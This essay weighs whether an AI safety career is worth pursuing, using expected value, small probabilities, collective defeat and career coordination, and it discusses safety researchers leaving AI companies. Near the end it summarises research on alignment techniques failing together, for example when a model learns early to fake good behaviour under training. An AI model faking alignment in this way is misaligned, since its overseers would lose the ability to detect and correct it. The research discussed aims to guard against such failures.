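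Voting involves even smaller chances. The probability of casting the deciding vote is roughly between 1/N and 10/N, where N is the number of voters, so in an election with 100 million voters it is at most about one in 10 million. If the better party would make everyone slightly better off, the total benefit can still be large enough to justify voting. Asteroid defence is a third case. The chance of an impact large enough to wipe out humanity is between one in a million and one in 10 million per century, but most people are glad that astronomers watch for asteroids.

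These comparisons are more persuasive as a defense against the charge of irrationality than as arguments for choosing a career. Voting takes only an hour. A safety inspector does devote a career to small risks, but she checks thousands of aircraft, so her chance of preventing at least one accident is much higher than the probability for a single flight. How we divide up an effort therefore affects whether it falls above or below the threshold.

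One commenter estimated an individual's effect on existential risk at about 50 in a million or less and still considered an AI safety career Pascalian. Another replied that few people would call a lottery Pascalian if it had a 1 in 20,000 chance of winning and a positive expected return. The first answered that the degree of commitment matters, so working on nuclear policy among other things is fine, but devoting a whole career to it is Pascalian.

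Expected value already takes account of what someone gives up by taking a job. If she would do more good elsewhere, that is reason enough not to take it. If she wouldn't, but is still reluctant to stake her whole working life on one small chance, her reluctance looks very much like difference-making risk aversion. The commenter had a better defence, which was uncertainty about whether maximising expected value is the right rule. Someone who shares that doubt might limit how much of her life she commits to conclusions that depend on the rule.

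### Small chances and poor evidence

Perhaps the size of the probability matters less than the evidence for it. Suppose astronomers could show, from long observation and a good statistical model, that a new tracking programme had a one in a trillion chance of preventing extinction. It would be reasonable to put that number into an expected-value calculation. Your estimate of the chance that the mugger is telling the truth is different because you made it up, and it could be wrong by many orders of magnitude.

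AI safety does worse on this test than on the one-in-a-million threshold, because estimates of what one researcher contributes rest on judgement. The writer who proposed the threshold would lower the estimate, perhaps by several orders of magnitude if the story seems outlandish, and then take the lower figure seriously. This is better than simply labelling the bet Pascalian, because a very good opportunity can still be worth taking after its estimate is cut sharply.

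Rethink Priorities examines a stricter policy called rounding down, which treats sufficiently small probabilities as zero and maximises expected value over what remains. This policy easily justifies refusing the mugger, but it can lead to bad outcomes in other cases. Suppose an asteroid is about to destroy the Earth, and a billion people could each fire a moderately expensive missile with a one in a billion chance of deflecting it. If their chances are independent and they all fire, they have about a 63% chance of success. But if each of them ignores chances below 1 in 100 million, nobody fires. This is called collective defeat, where several people each act on their preferences and together produce a worse result than they could have achieved.

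Rounding down also gives a person no reason to choose a missile with a one in a billion chance over an equally priced one with half that chance. It is also hard to justify setting the threshold at 1 in 100 million rather than some other number.

The best defence of the policy is that your evidence may be too coarse to distinguish a one in a billion chance from no chance at all, in which case you may be entitled to treat it as zero. Similarly, if your ruler is marked only in centimetres, you can't reliably tell a board 10.4 cm wide from one 10.6 cm wide. This defence makes the threshold less arbitrary, because it depends on how good the evidence is. But it is weaker if the missile's chance lies somewhere between zero and 1 in 900 million. Wasting a missile is much less bad than losing the world, so ignoring the chance seems reckless.

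Someone who wants to apply rounding down to an AI safety career must also decide whether to round the probability of catastrophe or the difference she makes to it. Suppose her work would lower the risk of catastrophe from 10% to 9.9999%. Neither number is close to zero, so rounding the probability of catastrophe changes nothing. To dismiss the career, she has to round down the one in a million difference between them. She is then again judging the difference she makes separately from the state of the world, as in Swap and sweeten. Greaves and her co-authors cite a finding by the philosopher Petra Kosonen that ignoring tiny chances of making a difference has problems similar to those of difference-making risk aversion. Evie, the donor in their example, therefore can't avoid those problems by calling her chance of preventing extinction negligible.

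### The chance of making things worse

The missile case becomes harder if a terrorist might steal the missile and use it to knock a harmless asteroid towards the Earth. The decision then depends on comparing two tiny probabilities, and poor evidence about either could reverse the answer. AI safety work has the same difficulty, because anyone estimating the chance that she will avert a catastrophe has to subtract the chance that she will cause one.

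Safety research could backfire in several ways. It might give decision-makers false confidence in a dangerous system. Publicity about the risks might attract people to the technology, and some observers think early warnings helped bring about DeepMind and OpenAI, two of the companies now building the most powerful systems. Successful research can also make AI more useful, and so more profitable. 80,000 Hours' *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023) gives the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. This technique made models easier to control, but it has arguably sped up the whole field.

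80,000 Hours guesses that much alignment research, which tries to make AI systems do what people intend, still reduces the risk overall, but says people strongly disagree about which research has done so. It thinks most other jobs at these companies mainly speed up AI, and it rejects the excuse that someone else would do the work anyway. A company usually offers a job to the candidate it expects to do it best, so if the work is harmful, hiring her probably makes the harm worse.

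The disagreement became much more public in September 2026, when Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude. In *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*, Nolan (2026) reported that important staff still at the company publicly endorsed the view that AI companies may be racing towards catastrophe. Evidently, not all of them concluded that they should leave.

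Two weeks after he left, Joe Benton explained his decision in *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (2026). He says safety researchers feel trapped because if they stop, less conscientious people will take their place, and if they continue, they may take part in enormous harm. Benton chose to join METR, an independent organisation that assesses the risks of AI systems, because he doubts that governments will restrain AI companies while the public can't see what the companies are doing.

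Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of modern AI research, went further in an open letter to the companies' researchers, *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (2026). He accepts that researchers have real reasons to stay, including access to information and resources that outsiders lack. But he thinks the companies' safety work is not slowing the race enough, partly because it can conflict with their main goal of making the next model easier to release. He also has an interest in researchers leaving, since he founded LawZero, a non-profit trying to build safer AI, and says it needs more people.

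*Several promising software engineers have asked me*, a post on the EA Forum, argues against even alignment jobs at these companies. It argues that building an aligned superintelligence takes far more resources than building one that merely works, and that the companies spend most of their resources on the second goal. Since nobody knows how close the danger is, the post calls all such work irresponsible. It is somewhat sympathetic to keeping people inside who could raise the alarm, but questions how effective they would be.

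In *Against SURA*, the writer Scott Alexander (2026) disagrees that everyone who cares about safety should leave. He favours working for a global pause in AI development, but wants a backup in case it fails. If the race continues and the most safety-minded companies are ahead of their rivals, they could use their lead, perhaps only a few months, to do alignment research before releasing superintelligence. They would also need good alignment teams. Alexander thinks some people would throw away this backup for a minuscule increase in the chance of a pause, or for no increase at all.

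Bengio and Alexander both think the danger is serious, so a better estimate of the baseline risk would not settle their disagreement. Their disagreement depends more on how likely a pause is, whether resignations make a pause more likely, and what safety teams could achieve without one. 80,000 Hours' rule of removing harmful options first is hard to apply when well-informed people disagree about which options are harmful.

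An applicant can still include the disagreement in her estimate. Suppose she thinks a particular job has a 60% chance of lowering the risk by one in a million and a 40% chance of raising it by the same amount. Her expected effect is then a reduction of 0.2 in a million, or 1,600 lives instead of 8,000. If she is slightly more pessimistic and puts both chances at 50%, her expected effect is zero.

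## Does it help to see oneself as one of many people working on the problem?

An applicant who estimates what she would add to AI safety usually treats everyone else's work as fixed. She could instead ask what the whole field, including her, might achieve. Difference-making risk aversion then looks worse, because a preference that seems cautious in one person can do real damage when several people share it.

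### Rio and Renzo

Greaves and colleagues illustrate the damage with two people, Rio and Renzo, who each choose between a safe project and a risky one. The safe project saves two lives for certain but also does a small harm, say a tenth of a life. The risky project has an even chance of saving four lives or none. The two risky projects are anticorrelated, so if Rio and Renzo both choose the risky option, exactly one project succeeds.

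| Choices | Total good done, in lives |
|---|---|
| Both safe | 3.8 for certain |
| One safe, one risky | 1.9 or 5.9, with equal chances |
| Both risky | 4 for certain |

If both people choose risky projects, they are certain to do more good than if both choose safe ones. But suppose each person counts the square root of the good they do themselves. A safe project then scores about 1.38 and a risky one scores 1, whatever the other person does, so both choose safe projects. This loses only 0.2 lives, but the loss can be much bigger. If each safe project also did 0.9 lives' worth of harm, they would still choose the safe projects and would achieve 2.2 lives' worth of good together instead of 4.

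This is collective defeat again, as when nobody fired a missile at the asteroid. It can have innocent causes. Two friends who want to eat lunch together may miss each other because each guesses wrongly where the other will go, or they may meet at the worse of two restaurants because each expects to find the other there. A phone call would solve either problem. People who disagree about the facts can also frustrate each other's plans.

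None of this applies to Rio and Renzo. They agree about the probabilities, they can predict each other's choices, and luck plays no part because the loss is certain. They could discuss the choice at length and still choose the safe option, because the better plan guarantees that one of them will save nobody and neither wants to risk being that person. Greaves and her co-authors therefore attribute the problem to the preferences themselves. People who share the same beliefs and maximise the expected goodness of the world can always avoid it. Once they settle on the combination of choices with the highest expected value, none of them can improve on it by changing their own choice.

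The authors admit that their argument isn't conclusive. Two people who care only about how the world goes can also defeat each other if one is more averse to bad outcomes than the other. They suggest that this is a failure to coordinate, much like a disagreement about the facts, whereas Rio and Renzo defeat each other despite having identical attitudes. Someone could also insist that benevolence is compatible with collective defeat. The authors find that unattractive, since benevolence is a virtue partly because it tends to do good, and this should remain true when many people have it.

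Ambiguity aversion, which Swap and sweeten did not rule out, faces the same problem. Suppose one person bets on black and another on red, and they can both use an urn with a known even mix or both use one with an unknown mix. Either way, exactly one of them wins. A win saves 10 lives with the known urn and 10.5 with the unknown one. If both dislike unknown odds enough, they will choose the known urn and together save half a life fewer. So this objection also applies to someone who prefers health charities because their odds are better known.

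Real projects are rarely perfectly anticorrelated, but having many independent projects has nearly the same effect. If 10,000 people took independent risky projects with Rio's odds, they would save about 20,000 lives, give or take 200. If they all chose safe projects, they would save 19,000.

### Why one person, and why one lifetime?

A post on the EA Forum describes four friends facing a world that could turn out in four equally likely ways. Each friend can either save one life for certain or take one of four long shots, each of which saves five lives in a different one of the four cases and none otherwise. If each friend scores an option by the square root of the lives they personally save, the certain option is worth 1 and a long shot about 0.56 on average. All four then choose the certain option and together save four people. If they applied the same risk aversion to the group's total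 instead, they would each take a different long shot and save five people for certain.

The same difficulty arises when one person makes repeated choices over time. Suppose she faces this choice every day for a year, and each day's result is independent. If she judges each day separately, she saves 365 people. If she judges the year as a whole, she should take the long shots, which would save about 456 people on average and have only about a 1% chance of saving fewer than 365. Her attitude to risk is the same in both cases, but her choice depends on whether she judges the days separately or together.

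She might say that a lifetime is the natural boundary because it is what she will look back on. That explains why she would be sad to have saved nobody, but not why the friends should save four people instead of five.

Greaves and colleagues note that Rio and Renzo would avoid defeat if they were averse to risk in the difference they make together. But it is hard to say why the group should include only the two of them and not everyone. Once it includes everyone, little is left of the wish to make a difference oneself, and Greaves and colleagues suspect that this reasoning leads back to ordinary benevolence. The risk aversion that remains is about outcomes, and it may well favour work on preventing catastrophes.

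### When tiny contributions add up

The same shift from one person to many offers a reply to the charge that AI safety work is Pascalian. In *AI safety can be a Pascal's mugging even if p(doom) is high*, Thornley (2026) described the stranger who offers to fix God's coin in exchange for a wallet. A commenter on LessWrong changed the story so that the stranger can collect an enormous number of wallets, which together produce a large change in everyone's prospects. Anyone who refuses each payment because its effect is tiny lets everyone go to hell to save some wallets. Similarly, if 10,000 people each lower the risk of an AI catastrophe by one in a million, together they lower it by one percentage point.

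This reply depends on the contributions adding up. In the original story, the stranger is probably lying, and paying him 10,000 times wouldn't make his story more likely to be true. Votes and aviation precautions do add up. For AI safety, the test is whether the whole effort has a reasonable chance of helping, which is easier to judge than the effect of one career. Kosonen (2023), in *Tiny probabilities and the value of the far future*, argues that it does. She assumes only a 0.1% chance that AI causes extinction in the next century, and supposes that $1 billion of safety work would remove 1% of that risk. The work would then lower the chance of extinction by 1 in 100,000, a figure she considers conservative.

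Looking at the whole effort also avoids a problem with ignoring small probabilities, since any effort looks negligible if you divide it finely enough. By one rough estimate, crossing a British road without looking carries about an 8 in a million risk of injury. Someone who ignored risks below 1 in 100,000 would never look, and over 60 years of daily crossings she would have about a 16% chance of being hurt. Similarly, an 80,000-hour career that lowers the risk of catastrophe by one in a million lowers it by only about one in 80 billion per hour, but that is no reason to skip each hour's work.

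The LessWrong commenter added the caveat that humanity's decision to put one more person's worth of resources into AI safety is somewhat different from an individual's decision to work on it. An individual controls only her own choice. If she joins, the other 9,999 people will mostly do what they would have done anyway, so she can't take credit for the whole percentage point.

A critic of Kosonen asked on the EA Forum why the group's probability should matter to someone who can't choose for the group. One possible answer is that people should follow the rules that would have the best results if everyone followed them. Another is that a person's decision is evidence of what similar people will decide. The critic doubted both. But someone who maximises expected value doesn't need either answer. If her own work would lower the risk by one in a million, it saves 8,000 lives in expectation, whether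 or not she sees herself as one of many. Seeing herself that way does, however, make it harder to justify rounding her effect on the risk down to zero.

### A portfolio of careers

80,000 Hours appeals to numbers differently when it argues for ambition. It says that if thousands of its readers took on projects with a 10% chance of success, hundreds would succeed. This is right on average, but how reliable it is depends on whether the projects fail for separate reasons.

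| 1,000 projects, each with a 10% chance | Likely number of successes |
|---|---|
| All independent | About 100, give or take 10 |
| All need one assumption with a 50% chance of being true; if it is, each has a 20% chance | Even chance of none or about 200 |
| All succeed or fail with one assumption that has a 10% chance of being true | 90% chance of none, 10% chance of 1,000 |

The average is 100 in every row, so for a risk-neutral person the rows would be equally good if each success saved a separate group of people. But a few successes might be enough to prevent an AI catastrophe, and the 500th would then add very little. In that case the first row is far better than the last, even for someone with no risk aversion.

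The outcome in the worst row would also be little comfort to a reader who took a long shot expecting other people's successes to make up for her failure. A charity that advises thousands of people could be strongly averse to achieving nothing and still recommend long shots to all of them, because it can expect some to succeed. A client with the same attitude would want the safer job, so her preference would conflict with the charity's advice. She can reasonably follow that advice if she shares the charity's aim of helping as many people as possible, but not if she expects it to satisfy her wish to be sure of her own impact.

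*AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) examines seven techniques for making AI systems behave as intended, and seven conditions under which such techniques might fail, to see how far the techniques would fail together. It starts from defence in depth, the practice of stacking several protections in case some fail. If ten protections each fail 10% of the time, independently of one another, all ten will fail together once in 10 billion times. If they always fail together, the chance of total failure is still 10%, the same as with one protection.

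The results are not very reassuring. Training on human feedback, training on feedback from another AI, and using a weaker supervisor to train a stronger model are all easy to add to today's systems, but they share five of the seven weaknesses. All three could fail, for example, if a model learns early to fake good behaviour, or if checking its work is hardly easier than doing it. Six of the seven techniques could fail if a model applies what it learned in training to new situations in dangerous ways.

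Dung and Mai see more promise in combining two techniques whose weaknesses mostly differ. In debate, two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question before a human judge. In representation engineering, researchers find and alter the activity inside a model that corresponds to traits such as dishonesty. Nobody has yet shown that the two work together in a leading model. Dung and Mai call their analysis exploratory, and they identify shared weaknesses without measuring how often the techniques would fail together. They also leave out monitoring and regulation, which may fail for other reasons. One weakness on their list is that companies may refuse to use a safe method if it makes their systems less capable, and political work could remove that weakness.

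They advise researchers to often prefer working on a technique that fails under different conditions from the existing protection, even if it is less reliable by itself. Suppose the existing protection fails 10% of the time. Adding another with the same failure rate doesn't reduce the risk if the two always fail together, but adding an independent one that fails 20% of the time cuts the overall risk to 2%.

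If a system has ten independent protections, any one of them is decisive only when the other nine fail, which happens once in a billion times. Someone who builds one of them hoping to personally make the difference will therefore almost certainly not do so, even though the system is extremely safe. One writer on the EA Forum describes safety engineering as non-heroic by design, because a last-minute rescue by one person shows that too much depended on that person.

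### Spreading out and playing safe

*Doing good together* is 80,000 Hours' fullest advice on working with others. It warns against "single-player" thinking, or choosing the best action on the assumption that nobody else will respond. Instead, it advises people who share an aim to list the best opportunities open to the whole community, estimate how many people each one needs, and then ask how they can move the community towards that allocation.

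The main reason to spread people out is diminishing returns. The first $10 million spent on alignment research probably does more good than an increase from $100 million to $110 million. 80,000 Hours suggests that even a community that fully agreed on priorities might put only about 40% of its people into the most effective problem area, put another 23% into the next one or two, and divide the rest among research into priorities, neglected areas and work with a high probability of success. It says these figures could easily be wrong by 10 percentage points or more.

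This does not mean that each person should divide her own efforts among several options. Greaves and colleagues give the example of Mustafa, who has $1,000 to donate and is choosing between bed nets and deworming. He thinks bed nets are slightly better, but that each programme has a 50% chance of doing no good in the long run. Splitting the money cuts his chance of achieving nothing to perhaps 25%, but also lowers the expected good he does. His donation is far too small for diminishing returns to matter, so splitting it only gives him reassurance that he is more likely to have done some good.

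A researcher who splits her week between technical work and policy, so that at least one will have been worthwhile, makes the same trade, and she may never become very good at either. She might have other reasons to try both, such as finding out which suits her. But 80,000 Hours thinks people in a community should be more willing to specialise, perhaps by spending several more years on a skill than they otherwise would. It admits that its earlier advice to build flexible skills encouraged people to take prestigious general jobs such as consulting. Similarly, it thinks a donor can reasonably keep her investments in a single risky business if other donors haven't invested in it, because the community's money is still spread out.

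Specialising well means considering what other people can do. Someone with a medical background might think AI is the most pressing risk and still do more good by working on pandemics, because few of her colleagues could take her place there. She would miss this if she only counted the lives that AI safety work is expected to save.

The advice also changes how Amy should think about being replaceable. Suppose a job does 10 units of good, and there is an 80% chance that an equally good candidate, Bob, would take it if Amy didn't. Amy then adds an expected 2 units through the job itself. She also has an 80% chance of freeing Bob to do something else. If his next-best option is worth 6 units, that adds another 4.8, for a total of 6.8. The added amount depends on how good Bob's alternatives are. In a field with many more applicants than jobs, he may go back to work unrelated to safety, and then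 Amy's total stays close to 2.

Adding up everyone's personal difference can also overstate what they achieved together. If two charities are both needed to raise $10, each can truthfully say that it made a $10 difference, because nothing would have been raised without it. Each might then spend $6 and think it worthwhile, although together they have spent $12 to raise $10. 80,000 Hours recommends that donors in such cases compare the joint result with the joint cost.

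This is hard to do in practice. EA Forum's *Altruistic coordination* notes that the communication and trust needed for coordination can take a lot of effort to maintain. An applicant also rarely knows what thousands of other people are planning. She can still ask an employer how she compares with other candidates, or look for approaches few people are pursuing.

Working alongside others is also a reason for restraint when a project could backfire. 80,000 Hours borrows an example in which scientists accidentally create an airborne form of HIV. Most think the discovery is too dangerous to publish, but one disagrees and mentions it at a conference. When anyone can act alone, the least cautious person decides for everyone. 80,000 Hours therefore advises people to avoid actions that many others in their community consider harmful, unless they have very strong reasons, and to follow the median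 view on risky ones. This rule would have stopped the scientist, but it helps less with safety jobs at AI companies, which Bengio and Alexander disagree about.
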